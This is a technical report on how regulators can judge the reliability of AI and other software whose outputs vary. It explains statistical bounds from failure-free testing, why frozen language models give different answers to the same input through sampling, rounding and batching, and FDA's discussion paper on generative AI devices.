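After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of surviving another 1,000. The observer can be 95% sure only that it will survive the next 53 hours. To claim much more, the observer needs strong evidence besides testing.

Regulators look for that evidence in the design. Engineers can read the code, trace it to requirements, and sometimes prove that it behaves correctly for a whole range of inputs. This analysis applies to one version of the program, and it is much easier if the program can do only one thing with each input. Because testing is limited, regulators tend to prefer products that are both frozen and deterministic.

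However, design analysis doesn't produce a failure rate. The aviation standard, quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, gave no guidance on methods that predict software reliability because they "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Littlewood and Strigini thought this left a gap, because a careful process does not prove that a product meets a target failure rate of 10⁻⁹. Another solution they described is to design the surrounding system so that it relies less on the software. UK nuclear guidance at the time told assessors never to assume that safety software failed less than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 tests without a failure can support that figure, and separate safety mechanisms have to provide the rest of the protection.

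Littlewood and Strigini returned to the question in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They still considered their basic message valid, although faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. With so many tests, the main doubt shifts to whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that marks the answers is correct. They also complained that some people used their argument to defend certification without any numbers. They had wanted regulators to admit how uncertain the claims were.

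### What a change does to the evidence

Aircraft enter service long before anyone has 10⁹ hours of evidence. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) explains how this can be reasonable. An airliner type might make 1,000 test flights before certification and eventually 100 million or more flights in service. But the regulator initially needs confidence only in the first six months of a small fleet. If those months pass without a failure, they become evidence for the next six months with a larger fleet.

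This works only while the product stays the same, because the 3/n rule assumes that p is the same for every test, and a new version may have a different p. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much harm a bad repair can do. In some large systems with a long history of repairs, the next repair is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

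Under the strict approach, each change therefore resets the count of clean tests to zero. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) states that IEC 61508 accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions of use. Salako, Strigini and Zhao consider this too harsh. Small changes rarely ruin a system, so the old record is still relevant, but it is hard to say how much less it is worth as evidence.

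### Carrying some confidence from one version to the next

Researchers including Bishop, Strigini, Salako and Zhao have developed a method for this, called conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts with a prior, which is a full description of how likely the assessor thinks each possible failure rate is, and revises it as results arrive. Few assessors have enough evidence to justify a full prior. In the conservative method, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, then calculates the worst result that any prior consistent with those beliefs could give (Salako and Muhammad, 2025, *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*).

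In an example from Salako and colleagues, the required limit is one failure in 10⁸ demands. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the developers of a single version met an engineering goal well below that limit. The assessor then needs 75.5 million demands without a failure to be 95% confident that the system meets the limit. Under the 3/n rule, which uses no prior belief, the assessor would need about 300 million.

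Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, extend the method to a change of version. The assessor needs a probability φ that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, however safe the old one really was. If the old version has a very long record without failures, the worst-case confidence in the new version after n clean tests is

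C = φ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [φ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

where p is the required limit on the failure probability and ε is the stricter engineering goal. The formula weighs two possibilities. With probability φ the change did no harm and the new version fails at rate ε, and with probability 1 − φ it fails at a rate just above the limit. Each clean test makes the bad possibility a little less likely.

Suppose the limit is 1 in 1,000, the goal is 1 in 10,000, and the regulator wants 95% confidence. An assessor who ignores the old record and is 80% confident that the new version meets the goal needs about 1,730 clean tests. If the old version has a very long clean record and the assessor is 90% confident that the change did no harm, about 830 are enough. An assessor who is already 95% confident in the change would need no new tests, because C equals φ before any are run.

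The argument therefore depends on φ, which the researchers suggest estimating from how often similar changes have done harm. It also depends on the condition "however safe the old one really was". This condition is reasonable when the change adds an independent safety monitor, because the new system should then fail only in cases where the old one would have failed too. It is less reasonable when a team builds a replacement from scratch with better methods. The replacement is probably safer, but the old system may have been unusually good.

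Salako and colleagues found that under this weaker assumption, a longer failure-free record for the old version can reduce confidence in the new one. In their examples, confidence peaks when the old version has handled roughly 500 million demands without failure, and then falls. Beyond that point, further success is mainly evidence that the old version was exceptional, which gives little reason to trust its replacement.

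Weaker assumptions can also mean that earlier evidence replaces little new testing. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city, with its software unchanged. In this example, 1,000 clean scenarios in winter replace only about 120 in summer.

Machine learning makes φ hard to justify. Retraining can change a neural network's answers to any input, so a manufacturer usually cannot show that the new version fails only where the old one did. φ is even harder to justify for an adaptive system, because its parameters may change before anyone has collected many failure-free results for them.

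### Stable behaviour and identical behaviour

Nothing in the derivation of the 3/n bound requires identical outputs. The tests must share one probability of failure, and that probability must stay the same when the product goes into use. For a deterministic model, it is Pai's sum over all the inputs that the model gets wrong. In a frozen model with varying outputs, each input x has its own probability q(x) of a wrong answer, and

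p = Σ q(x) · Pr(x)

A deterministic model is the special case in which every q(x) is either 0 or 1.

Two frozen models for reading X-rays could have the same overall failure rate but fail in different ways. Model A always fails on a particular 0.1% of the images it receives and never fails on the rest. Model B has a 0.1% chance of failing on any image. If testers draw 3,000 images at random, each model has about a 5% chance of producing no failures, so a clean result is equally good evidence for both.

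Engineers can look for the images that Model A gets wrong and work out what they have in common. They can't do this with Model B, because it has no group of images that it always gets wrong. But if Model A misreads a patient's X-ray, it will misread it every time, so running the image again won't reveal the mistake.

Unlike Model B, the adaptive alarm is deterministic but changes over time. As its average moves, so does its chance of missing a patient's decline. Butler and Finelli note that a system whose failure probability changes over time needs even more testing than one with a constant probability, because testers would have to estimate the probability at each point in the mission. The statistical argument therefore gives regulators a strong reason to want a frozen model but little reason to want a deterministic one. Even with a frozen model, drift in the inputs can change p.

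Determinism also guarantees less about new inputs than the infusion pump example suggests. It guarantees a repeated result only when the input is identical to a tested one, and a camera almost never takes exactly the same picture twice. Littlewood and Strigini explain why testers cannot assume that similar inputs are safe. An engineer who has loaded a beam with ten tonnes can infer that it will hold nine, but software has no such continuity. Unless engineers can analyse how a deterministic classifier treats whole ranges of inputs, its test results provide only an estimated failure rate for new inputs, as they do for a model whose outputs vary.

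The assumption of independence is a more serious weakness in the statistics, and it affects both kinds of model. Successive images from a moving car resemble each other, so a thousand clean decisions on one sunny afternoon are much weaker evidence than a thousand from different days. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) calculates the effect for an assessor who is not certain that decisions are independent. Worst-case confidence first rises as clean decisions accumulate but eventually falls towards zero, because a long clean run may only mean that driving conditions stayed easy.

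### Failure rates for hardware and for software

Regulators already accept components that fail at random, such as pump motors and sensors. In civil aviation, as Pai explains, manufacturers show that such failures are rare enough given the harm they could do. For a failure with minor effects, the limit is one in 1,000 flight hours. A critic of determinism might ask why a failure rate that is acceptable for a sensor isn't acceptable for a model that reads the sensor.

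The comparison between hardware and software failure rates is weak. Hardware rates mostly describe physical wear and breakage, which engineers can measure on many copies and often speed up with heat or vibration. These rates have traditionally left out design mistakes, which cause all software failures. Every copy of a program has the same faults. Software also has no obvious equivalent of heat or vibration, and its failure rate in one hospital may be a poor guide to its rate in another.

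Backup systems also help less with software. If two sensors fail independently, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the probability that both fail is 1 in a million. Littlewood and Strigini report that separately written programs fail together more often than this calculation predicts, partly because different teams make similar errors and partly because some inputs are difficult for any program. Two runs of the same language model have even more in common, so the second may repeat the first one's mistake.

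Even so, failure rates for machine-learning components may be unavoidable. Pai expects aviation regulators to require them, although conventional aircraft software is not assigned any. In the runway-sign example, the component containing the neural network has a target of two failures in 10,000 flights. By the 3/n rule, about 15,000 flights without a failure would support that target. That is a lot of testing, but it is feasible, and it would be just as feasible for a frozen model whose outputs vary slightly.

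Reproducing faults is valuable whatever failure rate a regulator accepts, because engineers improve a product by finding out why it failed. If an input makes a model fail in one run out of 100, an engineer who tries a repair would need about 300 runs of that input without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is now below 1 in 100. If the program is deterministic, one run is enough to check the repair on that input. Neither test shows whether the repair has caused failures on other inputs.

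### What logs and version records can replace

Good records can meet most of the need to reproduce failures. With a complete log, investigators can replay a failure repeatedly with only small numerical differences, even if the model drew random numbers. Salako and Muhammad describe such a log for a monitor that can overrule a self-driving car. Each entry would hold the software version, the conditions and the sensor history behind one decision. Full logging may not always be feasible, but an American field trial of safety warnings in connected vehicles came close. It recorded video and took vehicle data ten times a second, and analysts later classified the warnings as valid or false and looked for missed warnings.

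Replay shows what the software did, but it may not show whether the software was right. If the monitor braked and no accident followed, investigators have to simulate what would have happened without braking, whether or not the monitor is deterministic.

If a model is frozen, version records can show that the product in use is the approved one. A manufacturer can compute a checksum, a short code derived from the whole parameter file, and an inspector can compare it with the checksum on record. This check works equally well if the model's outputs vary. It fails for an adaptive system, whose parameters are supposed to differ from the approved ones. It also fails if a supplier runs the model on its own servers and won't let anyone inspect the file. In that case, comparing outputs may be the only possible check, and deterministic output makes the comparison much easier.

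Records can't ensure that test results apply in use, but a regulator can use them to check that the deployed model is the one that was tested and, with a log of inputs, whether conditions still resemble those in the tests. If both conditions are met, the measured failure rate applies in use even if the model isn't deterministic. However, a nondeterministic model may give a wrong answer to an input it answered correctly in testing.

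A regulator who wants like cases to get like treatment has to require deterministic output or limit how far outputs may differ, because logs cannot ensure it. Replaying a logged run might show that two patients received different doses because the software drew different random numbers, but the doses would still be different. Even deterministic output protects only patients whose records match exactly and whose doses come from the same version of the software.

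## Why can a frozen model answer the same input differently?

A frozen language model can answer the same input differently because its software picks words at random and its hardware rounds arithmetic in ways that depend on conditions the user can't see. One setting normally switches off the random choice. The rounding differences are much smaller but harder to remove, especially on a shared server.

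### Random choice and temperature

A language model gives every possible next token i (a word or part of a word) a score zᵢ, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature. The lower it is, the more the formula favours the tokens with the highest scores. Suppose a model has written "Take one tablet" and is considering three continuations:

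| Temperature | "daily" (score 2) | "nightly" (score 1) | "weekly" (score 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 0.7% | below 0.01% |

The formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so at that setting software always takes the highest-scoring token, a method called greedy decoding. Engineers can also keep a higher temperature and fix the seed of the random number generator, so that every run draws the same numbers.

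Some models reject or ignore the temperature setting. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of language models taking an economics exam, found that OpenAI rejects direct requests that set a temperature for its reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The same request succeeds through OpenRouter, a company that passes requests to many suppliers. According to DeepSeek's documentation, its reasoning model accepts the setting but ignores it. A manufacturer could therefore write "temperature zero" in its validation records for a model that was still choosing words at random.

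### Rounding and the order of addition

Greedy decoding removes the random choice, but the scores themselves can still change slightly between runs. Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post that the AI company published in September 2025, explains the effect with numbers of three significant digits. In that format, 1230 + 4 = 1234, which rounds back to 1230. The sum of 1230, 4 and 4 therefore depends on the order of addition:

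(1230 + 4) + 4 → 1230 + 4 → 1230

1230 + (4 + 4) → 1230 + 8 → 1240

The exact answer is 1238. Neither order is a mistake, since each step rounds correctly.

Large models usually run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips with many cores that work in parallel. To add a long list of numbers quickly, a GPU may split the list among several cores and then combine their subtotals. In the example, a single core adding from left to right gets 1230. If one core holds the 1230 while another adds the two fours, the combined result is 1240.

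According to Thinking Machines Lab, the results vary because the order of addition changes with the size of the job. The lab disputes the common assumption among engineers that the cores finishing in an unpredictable order causes the variation; *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of that explanation. Cores that add to a shared total as they finish would produce varying results, but the software that runs language models rarely works that way. It normally combines subtotals in a fixed order, whichever core finishes first. A test in the lab's post multiplies the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and gets exactly the same result each time.

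### Other people's requests

A server that runs a language model for many users processes their requests in batches. When traffic is light and a batch is small, the software may split each sum among several cores to keep them all busy. When a batch is large, there are enough sums for each core to compute whole ones by itself. The numbers for the same question can therefore be added in a different order when traffic is light than when it is heavy, and the model's scores will then differ in the last digits.

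The server is deterministic in the sense that identical batches produce identical answers, but each user controls only one request in a batch and can't see the others. This illustrates Lee's point that determinism depends on what counts as an input.

A server may also process a long prompt in pieces of different sizes, or reuse stored results from an earlier request that began with the same words (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026, *Vosti*). Like a change in batch size, either can change the order of addition.

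### Chips, software and suppliers

Different chips, and different versions of the mathematical software that runs on them, may split the same sum differently. The number format also matters. Many models run in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits, while the 32-bit format FP32 keeps about seven. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16 gives either 1 or about 1.0078, depending on the order. In FP32 both orders give the same result. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) warns that running a model in a different format can change the text it produces, which matters to anyone who needs exact replay or an audit trail.

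A manufacturer that uses a supplier's hosted model controls none of this. The supplier can move the model to other chips or install new serving software without changing the parameters. It can also replace the model with a new version under the same name. To the manufacturer, both kinds of change look like varying output.

Suppliers also make mistakes. *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) mentions an incident that Anthropic reported in September 2025. A fault in compiled sampling software caused anomalies in Claude's output, but only at certain batch sizes. A customer could have tested Claude thoroughly under light traffic and missed it.

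### How one changed word changes a text

A difference in the last digits of a score can change which token the model picks when the top two tokens are nearly tied. Usually it has no effect, because the best token leads by a wide margin. In a case Yuan and colleagues show, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another run of the same question gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Greedy decoding therefore picked "know" in the first run and "have" in the second. The model chooses each later token based on everything it has already written, so the two answers diverged from that point.

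*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) measured how such answers diverge. A model with 8 billion parameters received 350 requests, first one at a time and then at six per second, so that the server had to batch them. The two versions of each 512-token answer typically agreed for hundreds of tokens, and some agreed to the end. But once one token differed, the versions rarely matched for more than a few tokens before they differed again. Comparing them token by token can exaggerate the change in meaning, since one extra word shifts all the later ones.

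Longer answers are more likely to change between runs. If each token had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of changing, a 512-token answer would differ in about 40% of runs, and a 10,000-token answer in nearly all of them. This helps explain why Yuan and colleagues found the largest variation in reasoning models.

This variation also complicates replay, because an investigator who re-runs a logged question may get a different text, even at temperature zero. If the log includes the tokens the model originally produced, the investigator can feed those back in, so that one changed token can't alter the rest of the text, and check how probable each original token was at that point.

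Rounding differences affect an image classifier much less, because it computes its scores once and stops. Suppose it labels a vial defective if the score exceeds 0.5, and rounding can move the score by up to 0.0001. Only vials scoring within 0.0001 of 0.5 can change label. If scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, that would be 2 vials in 10,000.

### An insulin algorithm on new hardware

Rounding can matter in conventional medical software too. The DEKA Loop algorithm adjusts an insulin pump for people with type 1 diabetes, based on glucose readings and predictions up to six hours ahead. DEKA Research and Development adapted it from Tidepool Loop, an iPhone-based algorithm that the FDA had already cleared. DEKA moved the algorithm into the pump and rewrote it in another programming language, but intended it to work identically. DEKA had to show that it did in order to rely on Tidepool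 Loop's clinical evidence.

In tests described in FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for the device (K234055), DEKA gave both versions 25 predefined inputs. The two versions' recommendations for boluses (single extra doses) agreed completely. Their recommendations for basal insulin, the continuous background supply, were 99.97% equivalent overall, and DEKA attributed the discrepancies to the different floating-point hardware.

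DEKA then ran both versions through about a million random 24-hour scenarios. The results were numerically or clinically equivalent in 99.76% of them. Individual review of the other 0.24%, roughly 2,400 simulated days, found that small floating-point differences had occasionally pushed a value across a hard threshold in either the algorithm or the simulation software. Insulin affects later glucose readings, which affect later doses, so one crossing can change the rest of the day, much as one changed word can change the rest of a generated text.

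FDA accepted that the two products were substantially equivalent. It wrote in its summary that in all these cases the algorithm "behaved as expected". That is weaker than a finding that the differences were harmless, and the summary does not give how large the differences in dose or glucose were. Separately, FDA planned to order a study of the device after release because Tidepool Loop's clinical results might not hold for a broader group of patients.

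A rule requiring identical outputs on old and new hardware would have blocked this move, even if each version always repeated its own results exactly. Draft Annex 22's definition of determinism does not specify whether the hardware must be the same.

### How much do outputs vary in practice?

In the best-known measurement, Thinking Machines Lab ran the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero on a model with 235 billion parameters and got 80 different answers, as Khatchadourian and Franco report. The lab then rewrote the model's kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the GPU, so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch. With this method, called batch-invariant computation, all 1,000 answers were identical, according to *GYROval* (2026), a paper on testing language models. The experiment is strong evidence that batching caused the variation, although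 it used only one prompt and one model.

Yuan and colleagues also varied the equipment, running four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, one reasoning model's output text differed between combinations for over 90% of the problems in BF16, but for only 2.2% in FP32. Its accuracy in BF16 still had a standard deviation of only about 1 percentage point, compared with 9 points on a harder set. The harder set has only 30 problems, so 9 points corresponds to about three problems.

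A model's accuracy can stay nearly the same while its individual answers change. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave a model 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load, using the standard settings of SGLang, a widely used serving program. The model's text changed on 790 problems and its final answer on 33. Its accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%, a difference of four problems, because most of the changes cancelled out. This would reassure someone who wanted to know the failure rate, but a regulator who wanted identical patients to get identical treatment would need the individual answers to stay the same too.

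Hosted models show similar stability on average. *MemCode* (2026) reports several runs of GPT-4o-mini at temperature zero on 1,540 questions about long conversations. The best and worst runs differed by 13 correct answers, or 0.84 percentage points. Some of that difference may come from variation in the automatic marking.

Khatchadourian and Franco applied a stricter test to work that banks might automate. They ran five models 16 times under each set of conditions, 480 runs in all, and counted outputs as identical only if every character matched. These are the percentages of identical outputs at temperature zero:

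| Model | Questions about company filings | Database queries | Client summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite 3, 8 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium | 56% | 100% | 88% |
| GPT-OSS, 120 billion | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

They conclude that only the small models suit regulated financial work, and suggest that inconsistency appears as models get larger. The measurements don't support these general claims. A perfect score over 16 runs is compatible with a true consistency rate as low as 81%. The models also differed in design and in how they were served, so size may not be the cause. Thinking Machines Lab's result is evidence against an effect of size, since a model almost twice as large as GPT-OSS gave 1,000 identical answers once its kernels were batch-invariant.

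Agents, which are systems that let a language model take a series of actions such as looking up a record or sending a message, can also vary in which actions they take and in what order. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, analysed 2,957 runs on simulated office tasks. In one configuration, the agent reached the same decision in every run on 84% of cases but used its tools in the same order on only 26%. In some other cases it used the same tools in the same order and reached different decisions. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) repeated each task ten times, though not at temperature zero, and found between 1.6 and 3.3 different sequences of actions on average. An auditor who checks only the final decision may therefore miss differences in the agent's earlier actions, such as whether it alerted a supervisor.

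### What identical outputs cost

Deterministic output is easy to achieve in many regulated products. If a device classifies one image at a time, on one type of chip and with one version of its software, its batch size is fixed and can't change the output. Determinism is difficult mainly for large models that serve many requests at once.

Yuan and colleagues report that running such a model in FP32 makes differences rare but doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. They propose storing the parameters in 16 bits and calculating in 32. This uses 34% less memory than full FP32, but up to 3.4% of texts still differed.

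Batch-invariant computation removes the effect of batching if it works as intended, but it rules out some of the fastest ways of splitting the work. In an early test by Thinking Machines Lab, it increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a discussion of the post on OpenAI's developer forum. SGLang and vLLM, the other main open-source serving program, have since added deterministic modes. Gond and colleagues found that an SGLang server handling 11 requests normally produced 931 tokens per second, but about 415 if just one request needed deterministic output, because the whole batch then had to use the slower kernels.

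In the most recent comparison, from November 2026, Xin and colleagues tested two models on four GPUs. The deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings. The largest gaps came from tests in which requests arrived faster than the server could answer them, so they reflect an overloaded server more than normal use. The team's system, Detent, took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. It keeps most of the fast kernels but chooses among them before the server starts, so the choice can't depend on the batch. Another approach, *CoRun* (2026), pads batches to fixed sizes and reports 15% to 324% more output than batch-invariant computation. The slowdown from determinism is therefore shrinking quickly, although a manufacturer would have to adopt research software to get the best figures.

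A deterministic mode doesn't always produce identical results for the same input. Qin and colleagues compared the scores behind each token, bit by bit, in recent versions of vLLM and SGLang. Three of the four deterministic configurations passed every test on one Llama model, but all four failed some tests of every kind on a small Gemma model, including tests that changed only the batch. Many of these mismatches would not change a word of the output, and Xin and colleagues found no mismatches when they tested both programs on two other models. Still, a manufacturer would need to test its own model on its own equipment rather than rely on the name of a setting. Qin and colleagues also built Vosti, a serving program with a mathematical proof that batching and stored results don't affect its scores. It passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. The proof assumes that the compiler and the GPU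 work correctly, and Vosti currently runs on only one GPU at a time.

The restriction on hardware may last longer than the loss of speed. Detent and Vosti guarantee identical output only within a fixed configuration, including the chip and the software version. A manufacturer that wants to replay a decision five years later has to keep a matching machine or accept small differences. It would also have to treat new GPUs as a change to the product and put them through change control.

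Hosted models are harder to make deterministic. *GYROval* states that hosted services don't guarantee determinism, and quotes Anthropic's documentation that results at temperature zero "will not be fully deterministic". A manufacturer that needs identical outputs from a language model will therefore probably have to run one with publicly available parameters on its own servers, which rules out models offered only as a service.

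### Rephrased questions

A deterministic model can still make errors, and it can still answer rephrased questions differently. One nurse might ask whether a drug is safe in pregnancy, and another whether pregnant women should avoid it. These are nearly the same question, but the model receives different tokens. It could give each wording the same answer every time, yet the two answers could contradict each other. This may matter more than rounding for users who type their own questions, since few of them will repeat a question word for word.

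There is less evidence on rephrasing than on repetition. Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026), in *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*, asked the two chatbots 15 questions about bird flu, 30 times each. They also asked each question in five other forms, such as "Think step by step to answer", also 30 times each. A separate model rated how similar the answers were in meaning on a scale from 0 to 1, and the averages were between 0.93 and 0.97.

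Those scores are less impressive than they look. Texts whose measured meanings are unrelated still score 0.5 on this scale, and a similarity score can miss a small but crucial difference, such as a missing "not". The five forms also mostly changed the instructions on how to reason, but people rephrase questions in many other ways.

Dalla Pria and colleagues found that GPT-5 was more consistent across the five forms than across repeats of one question. However, they compared individual answers for the repeats and averages of 30 answers for the different forms. Averaging removes much of the random variation, so the result does not show that answers vary less when a question is rephrased than when it is repeated.

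## How can a system whose outputs vary be tested before release?

Testers usually run each case once, which is enough for a deterministic system. If outputs vary, they have to repeat each case, because a single run shows only one of the answers the system might give. Suppose a frozen model recommends the wrong dose for a certain patient record in one run out of ten. Ten runs have a 65% chance of revealing the fault at least once, and 29 runs have a 95% chance. Testers then have to decide what to measure across the repeated runs.

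### Accuracy, consistency and agreement

Let q(x) again be the probability that the model gives a wrong answer to input x. **Average accuracy** is the share of right answers over all cases and runs:

accuracy = 1 − Σ q(x) · Pr(x)

A patient whose record goes through the system once has this chance of getting a right answer. The chance of being **right on every one of k runs** is

Σ (1 − q(x))ᵏ · Pr(x)

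This matters when a system assesses the same case many times, as a hospital monitor might every hour. It can never exceed average accuracy.

**Agreement across runs** is the chance that two runs of the same case give the same answer. When there are only two possible answers, such as "normal" and "abnormal", it is

Σ [(1 − q(x))² + q(x)²] · Pr(x)

Agreement does not measure correctness. Khatchadourian's study of financial agents and Dalla Pria and colleagues' study of chatbots both measured forms of agreement, but a model could score well on either measure while being consistently wrong, like the tool in Bhandari's example.

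### Two models with 98% accuracy

Suppose the two X-ray models from earlier, which label each image normal or abnormal, now both have an error rate of 2%. Model A always mislabels the same 2% of images, while Model B has an independent 2% chance of mislabeling an image each time it reads one. If each model reads 1,000 test images once, both make about 20 errors, so the test can't distinguish them.

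When each image is run ten times, Model A is right every time on 98% of images, while Model B is right every time on only about 82% (0.98¹⁰).

Model B's errors are nevertheless easier to remove. A hospital could run each image three times and take the majority answer. That leaves Model A's error rate at 2%, because all three runs make the same mistake. Model B's majority is wrong only if at least two runs fail:

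3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.0012

The error rate falls to about 0.12%.

Real models' errors are usually somewhat correlated across runs, since a blurred image is difficult on every run. The table adds two such models. Model C fails half the time on 4% of images, and Model D fails 80% of the time on 2.5% of images. Neither fails on the rest, so both are also 98% accurate on average.

| Model | Two runs agree | Right on all ten runs | Error rate with a majority of three |
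|---|---|---|---|
| A: always fails on 2% of images | 100% | 98.0% | 2.00% |
| B: 2% chance of failing on any image | 96.1% | 81.7% | 0.12% |
| C: fails half the time on 4% | 98.0% | 96.0% | 2.00% |
| D: fails 80% of the time on 2.5% | 99.2% | 97.5% | 2.24% |

Voting doesn't help Model C, and it makes Model D slightly worse, because on its difficult images the majority is wrong more often than a single run. A vote helps only with cases that the model gets right more often than wrong. A manufacturer that proposes voting as a safeguard therefore needs to show how errors are distributed across cases, which average accuracy doesn't measure.

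### More runs or more cases?

Repeating cases doesn't replace collecting new ones. If testers run n cases k times each, the variance of the measured accuracy is

Var(q) / n + E[q(1 − q)] / (nk)

Here Var(q) measures how much the failure probability differs between cases, and E[…] is an average over cases. Extra runs shrink only the second term. For Model A that term is zero, so 1,000 images give a standard error of 0.44 percentage points whether testers run each image once or ten times. For Model B, ten runs per image reduce the standard error to 0.14 points.

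This affects what counts as n in the 3/n rule. Suppose a manufacturer runs 300 images ten times each and gets 3,000 right answers. If the model behaves like Model A, those runs count as 300 tests, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%, not 0.1%. The runs also have to cover the conditions of use, including busy servers, or they will understate the variation.

Marking the answers may cost more than producing them. Ten runs of 1,000 cases yield 10,000 answers, and someone has to judge each one if they are free text. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025) sorts evaluation into benchmarks, human evaluation and evaluation by another model, and discusses how each trades rigour against practicality and scale. Using a model to mark answers is cheap, but it has to be more accurate than the system it marks. If 200 of the 10,000 answers are wrong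 and the marker misjudges 5% of all answers, it makes about 500 mistakes while looking for those 200 errors. Clinicians would have to check a sample of its verdicts and correct the measured error rate for the marker's mistakes.

### Single-try and consistent accuracy in current models

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured how far consistency falls short of accuracy in 18 models. Its test has 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four, each with an original prompt and three close variants.

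On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly. Kelly and colleagues then required success across repeated runs and all the variants in a family. The same five models averaged 85.8% on that measure, although all five scored 100% when one success in four attempts was enough. Across the 18 models, the gap between the lenient and strict family scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the highest strict score, 92.4%, to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

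These figures reflect more than random variation, since a fully deterministic model would also fail a family if it always got one of the four variants wrong. The test is harder than its simple questions suggest, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it in four attempts. The scores therefore can't predict error rates in ordinary use, let alone in medicine. They do show that a model can solve a task without solving it reliably, which a test with one run per case would miss. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text.

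### FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

In August 2026, FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on how it might evaluate medical devices whose outputs vary. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance. FDA states that the paper does not propose policy changes or communicate what evidence the agency will expect in applications. The paper also leaves open whether existing law would allow the approaches it discusses.

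The paper starts from a grid for assessing risk. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a detailed account by a consultancy that helps companies bring devices to market, describes its two axes. One axis is what the software does, in four steps:

- It gives information without directing the user, as a cardiovascular risk score does.
- It directs the user towards an action, such as seeking emergency care.
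- It acts under a clinician's supervision.
- It acts autonomously.

The other axis is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Advice to use hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low and advice on adjusting insulin ranks high, although both are only information. Among autonomous actions, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

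FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the risk. A device for patients might rank as higher risk than one for clinicians, because patients are less able to spot a mistake. Reviewers would also consider how a long conversation might drift from general information into advice.

Under FDA's grid, a model would need more evidence as its autonomy and the possible harm increased, whether or not its outputs varied. If they did vary, the variation would be one of the things to measure. Draft Annex 22 would bar a model with varying outputs from critical work, however small the variation.

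### Benchmarks modelled on medical training

FDA's reasoning for the next step is that examiners can't test doctors on every situation they will meet, and that the same is true of a device that accepts any question. FDA therefore considers a "competency" assessment inspired by the way doctors train and qualify. It begins with benchmarking, which means large-scale testing outside the clinic. FDA would test the finished device as people will use it, and not just the foundation model, the general-purpose model on which the device is built. Innolitics lists ten elements in four groups:

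| Group | Abilities FDA might test |
|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies; staying within the device's scope; admitting uncertainty |
| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge; gathering information; calculations, such as doses by weight; communication |
| Generalizability | Robustness, reliability and reproducibility; performance in different groups of patients |
| Agentic competence | Planning safely, noticing faults in other software, and stopping for human approval before irreversible actions |

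The element on robustness, reliability and reproducibility covers repeated runs, rephrased questions, reordered inputs, and long conversations. It responds to advice from FDA's advisory committee, which recommended that premarket evaluation include repeatability, reproducibility, and the rate and severity of errors. The committee warned that manufacturers might struggle to supply this information when another company provides the foundation model.

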